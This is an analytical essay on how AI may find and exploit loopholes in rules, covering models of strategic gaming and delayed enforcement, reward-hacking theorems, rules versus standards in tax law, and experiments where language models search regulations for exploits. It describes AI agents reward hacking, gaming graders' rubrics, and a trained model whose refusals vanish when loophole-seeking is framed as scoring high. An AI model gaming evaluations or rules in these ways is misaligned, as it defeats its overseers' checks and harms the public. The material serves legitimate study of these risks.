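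Better detection changed the outcome far more than speed did. When half the applicants were good and the moderate banks could also recognise faking, 96% of starting points led to an outcome in which banks were moderate, bad applicants improved honestly and good applicants faced no extra costs.

Far-sighted gamers can also manipulate a rule-setter that reacts quickly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) recommends that a rule-setter facing such gamers react as little as possible to each piece of feedback and learn from it in delayed batches. A gamer who behaves oddly now to get a better rule later must then wait longer for the reward.

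Delay has its own dangers, however. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled an institution that punishes rule-breaking according to how common it was some time ago. If x is the share of agents breaking the rule, it changes at the rate

x(t)(1 − x(t))[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))],

where a is the gain from breaking the rule, C is the cost of punishment, p is the probability of punishment and Δ is the delay. Without any delay, x settles where the expected punishment cancels the gain. Above a critical delay it swings back and forth instead: agents break the rule while enforcement is still lax, the crackdown arrives after many have already stopped, and the cycle starts again. If x* is the level at which x would settle, the critical delay is

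Δc = π / [2k·a·x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)],

where k measures how abruptly the institution moves from tolerance to punishment. A harsher switch lowers the delay that the system can tolerate. For one set of values (a = 2, C = 7, k = 10 and x* of about 0.63), Δc is about 0.47 units of time. If agents switch between obeying and breaking the rule ten times as fast, it falls to 0.047. An institution that coped well with human gamers could therefore start to lurch between laxity and crackdown when AI gamers arrive, without having become any slower.

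Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network. Some followed a fixed policy, some reacted immediately to the current level of enforcement, and some learned from past punishments. A run counted as a "runaway" if the share of agents choosing the most extreme behaviour exceeded 40% at any time in its second half. Reactive agents had no runaways without delay, but 96% of their runs were runaways at delays of eight steps or more. Learning agents had runaways in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, and fixed-policy agents had none at any delay. Memory of past punishment made the learning agents more cautious when enforcement was lax.

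The word "runaway" is a little strong, since the average share in those runs never exceeded 30%. Itkin also acknowledges that delay does not destabilise every model of this type, and calls the equations "a caricature, not a forecast". The institution in them only punishes and never rewrites the rule, so the result applies to the enforcement step of the patch cycle and not to closing gaps.

### Does reward hacking ever end?

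Two recent theorems about AI training seem to conflict on whether repair can succeed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is a permanent feature of training. In their model, an AI agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities that its developer cares about, but the developer's evaluation covers only K of them. The agent gives weight λ to its score and 1 − λ to the developer's real aims. A measured quality therefore has a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w in its decisions, where r is the reward for that quality and w is its true value, while an unmeasured quality has only (1 − λ)w. As a result, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

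For example, suppose a developer values correctness and clarity equally but tests only correctness. If r and w are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for clarity. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on correctness and 20% on clarity, although the developer would have wanted an even split. A good test of clarity would correct this imbalance.

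The second part of the argument is that developers can't add tests fast enough. Each tool an agent can use adds something to evaluate, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent may combine them badly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities tested shrinks towards zero. Cheaper tests would delay this without preventing it. But the calculation counts all the qualities, and most pairs of tools may matter very little.

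Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. That reply is wrong as a general claim. If the score equals the developer's own weighted total of all the qualities, an agent that maximises it does exactly what the developer wants. The distortion arises when the evaluator misses some qualities or weights them wrongly, however many numbers it reports. The theorem also doesn't measure the size of the distortion, which would be slight for an agent with a small λ. Nor does it address speed, because the model covers a single period in which nobody revises the evaluation.

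*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) models the revision of a reward function. A developer writes a proxy reward and trains an agent on it. Judges then compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system or a simple imitation of human experts. An algorithm learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering it for behaviour the proxy had rated too highly, and training starts again.

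They proved that if a correction leaves the agent's policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference by the developer's true objective. The judges have already compared the two policies, and the corrected reward agrees with all their verdicts. If the reference were better, the agent would have changed its policy.

The proof assumes that judges never make mistakes and compare every course of action that either policy can produce, and that training finds the best policy for each corrected reward. Even then, it does not show that the policy will ever stop changing. "At least as good as the reference" can also be a low standard, since the reference may be poor.

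The experiments were in some ways more demanding than the theorem, because the simulated judges sometimes gave the wrong verdict. In one of the four tasks, self-driving cars had learned to raise the average speed on a motorway by blocking the slip road so nobody else could join. With repaired rewards, the agents did better than the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat every alternative tested. The researchers then trained new agents for longer on the repaired rewards. Performance held up or improved in the traffic task and in one about pandemic lockdowns, but it eventually got worse in a task about giving insulin to diabetic patients, apparently because the longer training let the agents find a weakness that the repair had missed.

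Both theorems can be true, because one compares the agent with the best possible use of its effort and the other compares it with a reference policy. An agent can beat the reference and still neglect something important. The assumptions about human judges do conflict, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that people can see everything that matters when they compare two courses of action, while Wang and Huang assume that no evaluation ever covers everything that matters. In Christiano's fictional examples of factories and drones, people lose that ability, and they could stop changing the reward simply because they notice nothing wrong.

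### Costs, moves and jumps

AI makes three assumptions shared by many of these models less realistic. The first is that gaming has a fixed cost. If the price of a book falls from $20 to $10, it is worth buying up to 199 books to get a place worth $2,000, so almost anyone can meet the school's requirement of 200. The school has to ask for 300 to get the same pupils as before, and the family with 120 books now has to buy 180. If AI could produce convincing evidence of ownership for almost nothing, no number of books would separate the two groups. The school would need a measure that is still hard to fake, such as an in-person interview.

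Strategic classification also assumes that the rule-setter knows every application people could submit. A rule-setter that moves first can allow for gaming it has thought of, but not for a new exploit, which is a move it doesn't know exists. Models find such moves in experiments such as SocioHack. This is a more serious problem for slow rule-setters than for fast ones. A spam filter that retrains every few hours can respond to a trick nobody predicted, while legislators have to foresee it or wait until they next amend the statute.

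The convergence theorem requires small changes in a rule to have small effects, and shared discoveries make sudden jumps more likely. If one copy of a model finds that a slightly altered form qualifies for a tax credit, and all the other copies receive that finding the same day, a minor change to the rule can have a very large effect. Retraining could then alternate, as in the example with 1 and 0. The authority might close a scheme, see claims collapse, relax the rule for honest claimants and be flooded with claims again. The release of a stronger model can also shift behaviour, even when the rule has not changed. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for such outside shifts and concludes that a rule-setter facing them can no longer simply aim to settle on one fixed rule.

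Rule-setters who can experiment don't need to know the costs and moves in advance. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a method that tries slightly different rules, observes how people respond to each, and improves the rule step by step. The method still requires the performative risk to change in a regular way from one rule to the next, and it suits an online platform, which can change a setting for a day, much better than a parliament. A parliament could instead have AI search the draft law for loopholes, as Schneier suggests, but the search would confirm only those it could test without a real tax office or court.

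## Legal theory: fixed rules or broad standards when loopholes are found quickly

Lawmakers who can't foresee every loophole can leave part of the law for a court to fill in later. A *rule* fixes in advance what people may do, while a *standard* states an aim that a judge or official applies to each case afterwards. Arms control uses both. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, puts its tightest controls on missile systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. An engineer can avoid the tightest missile controls by designing for a range of 290 km, but no quantity of anthrax is automatically safe from challenge under the convention.

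### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out its content before anyone relies on it. A standard costs more each time it applies, because people have to judge what it requires of them and a court may later have to decide whether they were right. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often.

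If D is the cost of drafting and u the cost of each use, the two kinds of law cost the same after

n = (D_rule − D_standard) / (u_standard − u_rule) uses.

Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to draft and 1 per use, while a standard costs 200 to draft and 3 per use. The rule costs 800 more to draft but saves 2 per use, so it breaks even after 400 uses, which takes nearly five months at 1,000 uses a year. If the rule lasts five years, it costs 6,000 in total, against 15,200 for the standard. But if a loophole makes the rule worthless after a month, or about 83 uses, it has cost 1,083, while the standard would have cost about 450.

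A rule that keeps failing can still cost less than a standard if repairs are cheap. If the rule fails every month and each repair costs 100, the first year costs 3,100, compared with 3,200 for the standard. If each repair costs as much as the original draft, the first year costs 13,000.

AI could shift the break-even point in either direction. If it cut the cost of drafting the rule to 300, the rule would break even after 50 uses, or less than three weeks. If it halved the cost of applying the standard, the rule would need 1,600 uses, or about 19 months. Much therefore depends on whether the cost of drafting rules falls faster than their useful life.

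The calculation leaves out the damage people do through a loophole before it closes, which counts against the rule. It also leaves out a benefit of rules. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can learn beforehand what it requires with little effort or expense, as they often can with a rule.

### Standards against schemes nobody foresaw

Tax courts have long used standards against clever schemes. Under *substance over form*, a court bases the tax on what a transaction achieves, whatever its legal form. American courts also developed the *economic substance doctrine*, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010. A deal passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose besides saving that tax. A *general anti-avoidance rule*, which is a standard despite its name, applies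 a similar idea across a whole tax code. New Zealand's rule makes a tax avoidance arrangement void against the tax authority.

A judge can apply these tests to a scheme that no legislator imagined. If an AI system combines twenty provisions to turn a large profit into a loss on paper, lawmakers who rely on rules alone have to work out which provision to amend. Under the economic substance doctrine, a judge only has to see that nothing changed except the tax bill. To pass the test, a planner has to add real business or real risk, which costs money, so fewer schemes are worth trying.

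Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, recommends rules for common situations and a strong standard that overrides them when they produce perverse results. The essay replies to Peter Canellos, a tax practitioner who had argued that courts could already tell tax shelters from real transactions, and that people bought shelters because they were betting they would not be audited. Weisbach answers that courts often approve shelters. In a 1953 case, a company gave its few shareholders preferred shares, and two days later nearly all of them sold those shares to two insurance companies. Everyone expected the company to buy the shares back within seven years. The shareholders had in effect taken cash out of the company, but the court let them treat it as capital gains, which were taxed more lightly, and Congress had to change the law. Congress also had to act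 after a court accepted a shell company in the Netherlands Antilles that existed only to avoid tax on borrowing.

Weisbach picked cases that supported the argument, so they don't show how often standards fail, but they do show that a standard's strength depends on judges' willingness to use it. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, reports that textualist judges, who give priority to a statute's wording, have increasingly rejected or limited these doctrines so that taxpayers can rely on the law. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, attributes some of the inconsistency to tests that weigh the facts of a deal but ignore the statute involved. Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut.

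In 2010, Congress left courts to decide when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. General anti-avoidance rules have a similar weakness. *Gladwellian Taxation* (Loutinsky 2012) describes them as broad and flexible but dependent on judges, and finds that legislatures must often rewrite them. So standards also need patches, usually because judges have read them narrowly rather than because someone has found a gap in a definition.

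### How standards wear out

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who study how businesses escape legal control, use the term *creative compliance* for keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they link it to a preference for precise, easily administered rules. Creative compliance is common well beyond tax. The Treaty of Versailles limited the tonnage of German warships, so Germany built the "pocket battleship", a compact ship with unusually heavy guns. Germany also understated the ships' weight, so this was partly cheating rather than creative compliance.

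Standards can become almost as easy to game as rules. Frederick Schauer argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that rules and standards grow more alike over time. Judges add exceptions to rules, and they add tests to standards until advisers can follow the tests like rules. Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* examines the US Supreme Court's attempts to stop lower courts from turning standards into rules. AI would probably make such tests more useful to advisers, because a model can read every judgment on a doctrine and suggest the most aggressive scheme that fits them all.

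Almendares and Gilbert (2025) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that standards can increase compliance by obscuring how much enforcement the state can manage. Someone who breaks a clear rule without consequence learns that enforcement is weak, but someone who tests a vague standard without consequence may not know whether enforcement is weak or the conduct was lawful. If many copies of a model pooled their users' experiences, however, they could probably tell which was true much sooner than any one user could.

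Vagueness also burdens people acting in good faith. A small business may pay for advice about an ordinary sale, or give up the sale. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance* examines this problem using New Zealand's provision, and treats a precise definition of taxable income as a basic need of tax law. Weisbach considers the objection overstated, because businesses already live with uncertainty about the weather and about what counts as negligence. Weisbach also argues that if a strong standard catches a few harmless deals, taxpayers are good at getting Congress to correct it. These arguments are more convincing for large companies than for small businesses without lobbyists.

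Slow courts may be a bigger problem. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* calls general anti-avoidance rules "notoriously difficult to apply", especially in common law countries with long, detailed tax codes. If AI systems produce 1,000 variants of a scheme and a court can decide 50 a year, it will take 20 years to decide them all. One judgment may settle many variants, and penalties may deter people from trying the rest, but planners have an incentive to make each variant look different. In the earlier example, the cost of 3 per use would then rise. Kaplow's analysis favours standards for unusual conduct, but AI could make such conduct common, which would weaken the case for standards.

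### Making promoters report their schemes

Governments can notice loopholes sooner by requiring people to report schemes. Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS), introduced in 2004, requires a scheme's promoter to describe it to the tax authority, normally within five working days of making it available to clients. The authority issues a reference number, which clients enter on their returns so that officials can find everyone who used the scheme. DAC6, a 2018 EU directive, covers cross-border arrangements that have certain warning signs. Advisers, or in some cases taxpayers, have 30 days to report them, and tax authorities share the reports across the EU.

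Weisbach expected disclosure to do little for audits. Most shelters reduced a company's taxable profit without reducing the profit it reported to investors, and companies already had to reconcile the two figures on their tax returns. He expected disclosure to help policymakers learn about schemes sooner. At the time, some descriptions of schemes reached the US Treasury anonymously in plain brown envelopes.

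Early notice can be very effective. The Treasury once ruled against a financial product that would have let companies treat equity as debt. It ruled before the product went on sale, so taxpayers never got to use it. More often, the steps after notice still cause delay. Lawmakers eventually stopped companies from using a technique called the leveraged Morris Trust to sell businesses for cash without paying tax, but the change applied only to future deals, so companies that had already used it kept their savings.

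Faster patching also has a drawback, which Weisbach takes from the tax scholar Joseph Bankman. Each time the government shuts down a shelter, it creates demand for the next one, and each new provision makes the code more complicated for everybody else. Weisbach concludes that disclosure followed by frequent amendments is worse than one broad standard.

The British experience supports both sides. The National Audit Office reported in 2012 that disclosures had helped the tax authority change the law, but that about 41,000 cases involving marketed schemes were still open. Officials had learned of the schemes much faster than they could resolve the cases. American officials have to sort through thousands of disclosure statements, and cautious taxpayers have a reason to report harmless deals too, which makes the abusive ones harder to find.

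AI might also undermine these regimes because they depend heavily on promoters, who have to explain a scheme to sell it. If a taxpayer's own AI system devises a scheme for a single return, there may be no promoter. The duty to report may then fall on a taxpayer who doesn't realise the return contains a scheme.

### What each side controls

Unlike most other defenders, governments decide who hears a dispute and under what procedure, so they could create a specialist tribunal for cases about AI regulation. This would shorten the wait for a hearing, although constitutions limit how far a government can keep people out of the ordinary courts. Legislatures can also overturn court decisions, but in the cases Weisbach describes, Congress often did so only after taxpayers had won.

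A government can go further and require a licence, so that anything nobody foresaw is forbidden until an official permits it. This protects strongly against unknown exploits but is expensive for honest people. It might work for training the most powerful AI models, which few organisations can afford to do, but no government could license every contract or tax return.

Drafters also control the timetable, so they could spend six months testing a bill in private with the best AI available and publish it only when they were satisfied. This advantage shrinks after publication, because the text stays the same while the models used to search it for loopholes improve. Public consultation reduces it further by giving outsiders the draft before it takes effect.

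Some governments may also be able to reserve the strongest models for themselves, which would give their drafters better tools than most private parties have. Private parties could still search for loopholes with weaker models. In the SocioHack experiments, a small model that is free to download rediscovered many historical loopholes.

Regulated parties have their own advantages. A company can adopt a new AI tool as soon as its managers approve it, while a ministry may first need a procurement process and a budget. The company can also read the whole law, while officials know little about the company's plans. Disclosure duties reduce this information gap but don't help ministries adopt tools faster.

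In law, an attacker needs to succeed only once if they can keep what they gain. Someone who finds a valid gap in a rule usually keeps the savings made before the rule is amended. Under a standard, a court can demand the unpaid tax even years later, and American law adds a 20% penalty when a transaction lacks economic substance, or 40% if the taxpayer failed to disclose it. Some gains are harder to take back. A company that uses a loophole in AI regulation to build a stronger model can use that model to find the next loophole, and a court can't undo what the company has learned.

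AI also brings in people who never looked for loopholes before. It isn't worth paying $2,000 for a legal opinion to save $300 in tax, but it is worth paying a dollar for computing. Some laws probably work only because avoiding them costs more than it saves, though nobody knows how many. A government that protected its most important regulations could still lose revenue through thousands of provisions it neglected.

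Governments have to decide to use their advantages, often by passing new laws, while companies and individuals gain theirs as AI gets cheaper. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025), in *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, call for research into procedures that could patch legal gaps quickly. They warn that lawmaking is often slow by constitutional design, so speeding it up may be unwise and sometimes illegal. Governments are therefore more likely to keep up in a few high-stakes areas that they prepare for than across the law as a whole.

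### Standards applied by machines

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every situation. People facing a decision would receive only the command that applied, which Casey and Niblett call a *micro-directive*. For example, a driver might get a speed limit calculated for that car, road and weather. In Kaplow's terms, micro-directives are extremely detailed rules, because people learn their content before they act. A later proposal keeps the standard but has AI imitate the judges who apply it, so that people can find out in advance how a court would probably rule.

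Either system would help people who want to obey the law and shorten the queue for hearings. It would also give loophole-seekers a quick test, which they now lack. A planner who has to wait two years for a tax office to challenge a return could instead submit thousands of variants to the machine and keep the one it approved. The machine's answer is a proxy for what lawmakers wanted, and a large search would tend to find cases where the two differ. The operator could limit the number of queries, but that would also make the service less useful to honest people. It could instead let a human judge overrule the machine afterwards, but that would bring back much of the uncertainty the system was meant to remove.

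The legitimacy objection would remain even if the machine made few mistakes. Elected representatives would vote for a general goal, while a system that few people understood would decide what that goal required of each citizen. Voters could not read the catalogue, and a citizen might see no reason for a command beyond the machine's prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that handing too many legal functions to AI could harm democratic responsiveness, intelligibility and predictability, even if the systems did as their operators intended. They think people should probably keep some roles, such as judging in the court of last resort. Citizens could then appeal a wrong command to a human judge, but appeals would still take as long as judges need to hear them.

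## Experiments in which models search rules for loopholes

Researchers have built small simulations in which a machine judges every scheme immediately, and have tested language models on real tax law. The results give a first measure of how well models find loopholes and how well their patches hold.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations that had been amended to close loopholes, removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. One is an American rule on when company insiders may trade shares. Another covers the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote another 20 settings around planted loopholes, and people checked them. The last 20 retell those in invented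 worlds, where a hospital might become a "restoration sanctum", so that a model can't recall a famous case.

### One round of training

In one of the historical settings, the model plays an airline passenger. It reads the airline's conditions, the scoring rules and all the patches so far. It earns a point for each dollar it saves on the fare and 50 points for arriving, and it loses points for penalties from the airline. The model can't see which actions the simulator recognises or what each one leads to.

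The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model from 2025 that anyone can download. In each round it writes six plans in ordinary prose. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then works out which of the listed actions a plan involves, what happens as a result and how many points the plan earns. These points determine the reward for a valid plan,

R = η + q,

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is its rank among the round's valid plans on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks a patch or makes no sense gets a reward of 0.

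Suppose the best score so far is 200. Two of the six plans break a patch, and the others score 150, 180, 220 and 260. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the four valid plans get rewards of 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 2, and the average over all six is 0.83. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The plan that scored 180 gets exactly the average reward, so it has no effect.

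A language model then writes a patch for each successful exploit, and the patch goes into the instructions for the next round. Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each setting. The model writing the plans is told only to earn a high score within the rules, not to look for loopholes.

One of the airline plans relied on hidden-city ticketing. A ticket from New York to Denver with a change in Chicago can cost less than a ticket to Chicago, so a passenger bound for Chicago buys the longer trip and skips the last flight. The plan also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go to Denver, and keeping the booking off any frequent-flyer account. Gemini 3 Flash, which also served as the judge, matched the plan to nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. That seems generous, since the paper counts the plan's advice to compare fuel surcharges as an attack on weak auditing of those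 surcharges, though any careful traveller would compare them.

### What the models found

The researchers compared the trained model with three other methods that were also allowed 60 plans. "Best-of-N" generated them all at once, without feedback. Repeated prompting showed the untrained model each new patch, and evolutionary search had a model combine and alter plans that had scored well. In the table, "found" is the share of amendments whose loophole the method discovered, averaged over the settings. Precision is the share of a method's strategies that matched any amendment.

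| Method | Found, historical | Precision, historical | Found, synthetic | Found, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training gave the best results on the real regulations but not on the planted loopholes. The researchers suggest that this is because real rules have several weak points, so it helps to keep adapting after the first one closes, while each planted setting centers on one flaw.

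Best-of-N is roughly what many copies of a model would do without sharing anything. Its first strategy covered 33.75% of the historical amendments on average, its first ten covered 51.56%, and all of them together covered 53.75%. Extra attempts by the same model soon added little, as Fortuna and Bertalanič also found with mathematics problems. The trained model led best-of-N by 10.6 percentage points at the first strategy and 7.5 at the end. Learning from earlier rounds can hardly explain a lead that was there from the start, so part of it may come from how each method picked its first strategy.

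Memory is also hard to rule out, because the historical loopholes are all public. When a drug company sues a generic rival over a patent, American law automatically delays the rival's approval by 30 months. In the drug-patent setting, the first patch stopped companies from collecting several of these delays, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to challenge in 2013. Later patches restricted moving patients to slightly altered versions of a drug. Congress has considered such restrictions but not enacted them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* presents this sequence as evidence of novelty, but it could equally mean that the model had read about the three practices, which writers on drug policy have discussed for years.

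But memory probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers asked the model for a loophole, its answers covered only about half of the strategies the trained model found in the historical settings. Best-of-N also did well in the invented worlds, which no training text could have described, although the loopholes planted there may be easier to find than real ones.

The figures for new loopholes should be read with more caution. In the historical settings, 12.8% of the trained model's valid strategies were not covered by any amendment in the answer key, compared with 34.2% in the synthetic settings and 32.6% in the fictional ones. The researchers examined the 29 uncovered historical strategies and concluded that most were lawful conduct that happened to score points.

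The skill carried over between subjects. After training only on the historical settings, the best version of the model scored over 15 points higher on the planted loopholes than versions trained directly on the settings that contained them. The researchers grouped 781 strategies into 167 patterns, 23 of which appeared in unrelated areas of regulation. Four other small models, trained the same way, found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes.

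Existing safeguards did little to stop this. The untrained model often refused when the researchers asked it outright to game a rule, but almost never when they asked for a high score. When they asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. The researchers also tried several changes to the training on three of the regulations. The model had found 70% of the known loopholes in these regulations under normal training, and it still found at least 57% with every change.

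Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, calls the high scores "totally unsurprising" in his newsletter *Import AI 460* and describes the tasks as "basically capability evals". The experiments measure ability better than inclination, because the model's only goal was to score points. A deployed assistant has other instructions to weigh, though a user could give it much the same goal.

### Why the patches failed

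The researchers extended five of the historical settings from 10 rounds to 100. These runs produced 219 distinct loopholes and 198 patches. The best score came in the first round for airline tickets, the second for credit cards and about halfway through for government procurement. The models kept finding new loopholes to the end, but the later ones tended to earn less. That is somewhat reassuring for regulators if loopholes that earn their users less also do less harm.

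It is hard to tell whether the patches were working. In the last round, they blocked every plan in four of the settings, and 17% of plans got past them in the fifth. But 17% would be one plan out of six, and six plans are too few to show that a set of rules is sound. Where the patches blocked every plan, they may also have started to forbid honest ones.

Many patches banned the particular way a plan had earned its points but did not address the underlying mechanism. For example, if a credit-card company bans buying gift cards to collect points, a customer can buy prepaid debit cards instead, use them to pay the bill and keep the points. A ban on any purchase that the customer can turn straight back into money would stop both, much as an anti-avoidance standard catches tax schemes that nobody listed. In both the credit-card and drug-patent runs, later plans kept the old mechanism but complied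 with the wording of each patch. A language model rated the patches as practical to enforce and narrowly aimed, but only moderately good at closing the wider family of exploits.

In a separate test, the researchers pooled the strategies from all the methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds. The trained model's strategies survived much longer than those from evolutionary search. Many of the evolutionary search strategies had seemed independent of one another but failed quickly as the shared patches accumulated. Some had padded a simple trick with imaginary technology, such as "micro-entropy pulses" to hide a booking from an airline.

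When the researchers multiplied every penalty in the scoring rules by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still rediscovered most of the historical ones.

Patches hold better when someone attacks them again before relying on them. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tests this on rubrics, the lists of criteria that AI graders use to score answers. One model writes an answer that earns a high score without deserving it, another repairs the rubric, and the first attacks the repaired version. Over the repairs, the undeserving answer's average lead in score over an honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Training with the repair rounds raised accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%.

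Even so, only 22% of the repaired rubrics stopped the attacker from winning. The researchers kept the others too, because each was better than the original. A legislature could accept an imperfect amendment for the same reason, but testing it would be harder. A rubric covers a single task and comes with an honest answer for comparison, while a tax code applies to millions of different taxpayers.

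### A language model as referee

Gemini 3 Flash both simulated each plan's consequences and judged whether the plan matched an amendment. If the model applies a rule incorrectly, that error can raise a plan's score in training and later cause the plan to be counted as a discovery.

To check the judge, the researchers had people label 100 pairs of strategies and amendments without seeing its answers. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93 pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Another version of the paper reports much weaker agreement of 78.3%, with a kappa of 0.55, on the 83 pairs where two human annotators agreed. In that check, people rejected 12 of the 36 matches that the judge had accepted. Some of the rejected strategies did exactly what an amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes from a website. The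 judge also rejected some matches that people accepted, but if the weaker result is closer to the truth, the 61.25% may well be too high.

Another limit is that a plan earns points only through actions on the simulator's list, so the experiment can hardly reward a trick that its builders never imagined. The model also learns its score almost immediately, unlike a real taxpayer. In the simulator, no official investigates the passenger, and no company loses customers after a scandal. These simplifications probably make loopholes easier to exploit than they are in practice.

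Other simplifications favour the rule-setter. Each patch takes effect in the next round, with no consultation, no vote and no honest users to object. The experiment therefore tests whether immediate patches work, and many did not. It provides little evidence about whether institutions are fast enough. Human drafters might have written better patches, but the researchers did not test that. They describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic damage.

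### Tests on real tax law

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 36 known American tax strategies. Most came from the tax authority's public list of schemes that taxpayers must disclose. The authority deliberately leaves the details out of that list, so an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy. Many lawyers who could do this charge over $1,000 an hour.

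One strategy is meant to let an American taxpayer claim a foreigner's $80 loss on an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust, and a later step gives the American the power to take the property out of a smaller trust. For every strategy, the researchers also wrote a sabotaged version that could not work. In the sabotaged version of this one, the foreigner gets that power instead, so the American has no loss to claim.

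The researchers then asked the models whether each strategy was viable, meaning that it had enough legal support for a taxpayer who disclosed it to avoid penalties, and whether it was correct, meaning that it would succeed in court. Without an expert's analysis, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 each judged 35 of the 36 real strategies viable, and Google's Gemini 2.5 judged 34 viable. But o3 also judged 12 of the sabotaged versions viable, Gemini 14 and Claude 20. An expert would have rejected every sabotaged version. The models often invented facts that would let a broken scheme succeed.

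None of the three models called a sabotaged version correct, but that result means little because the researchers had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until all three models answered this question correctly.

When most proposed schemes fail, a weak checker can pass far more bad schemes than good ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 schemes, of which 10 are viable, and o3 checks them as accurately as it did in the test. It would pass nearly all of the 10 good schemes and a third of the 990 bad ones, leaving about 340 for a human expert to read. Generating schemes faster would only give the expert more to read. A taxpayer willing to risk an audit might act without the expert's review, but a tax authority would need that review before trying to change the law.

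Models were less reliable at inventing schemes than at recognising them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found none that consistently produced workable strategies from scratch, and they described the models' performance as mediocre with "occasional flashes of brilliance". For example, o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, devised a strategy that appears to be new and workable. The researchers knew of no earlier case of a language model doing this. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so the error rates probably overstate how often the best current models would fail.

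Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, give language models a smaller role. A model turns legal conditions into computer code, and an ordinary search program looks for the schemes. The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can create foreign subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it to one of them. Sales are fixed at $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda serves only as a tax haven.

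A company that owns the patent can charge a licensee 90% of its revenue. If a German subsidiary with $300 million in revenue pays $270 million in royalties and can deduct them, Germany can tax only the remaining $30 million. The program tried many arrangements and ranked those that sell in all four countries by profit after tax and set-up costs. These arrangements all had the same sales, so their profits would be nearly equal if the tax rules treated them alike. But profits fell in sharp steps down the ranking, and each step suggested a different tax scheme. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch law about dealings with low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. Together these provisions form the "Dutch sandwich", part of a scheme that multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020.

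The advantage of this approach over asking a model for ideas is that every step refers to a particular provision, so an official can see why a scheme works and which law to change. But the researchers chose a small set of laws to illustrate a loophole they already knew about. Extending the method to a whole tax code would require an enormous amount of translation, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that such efforts can grow that far. The translations also need checking, since the language models got them right only some of the time.

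### Gaps that disrupt a government

Legal gaps can disrupt government as well as reduce tax revenue. *Legal Zero-Days* takes its main example from Australia, whose constitution bars citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament. In 2017 a senator resigned after learning that he was still a New Zealand citizen, and other members began checking their own citizenship. That October, the High Court disqualified five politicians, including the deputy prime minister, and the government temporarily lost its majority in the lower house. The rule had been public for more than a century, and many of those affected had not known they were foreign citizens.

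Someone could cause this disruption just by comparing a known rule with facts about particular people, a kind of search that AI can do with little effort. The rule was slow to fix because Australia can change its constitution only by referendum. But politicians could renounce their other citizenships before standing again, which dealt with the immediate problem without changing the text.

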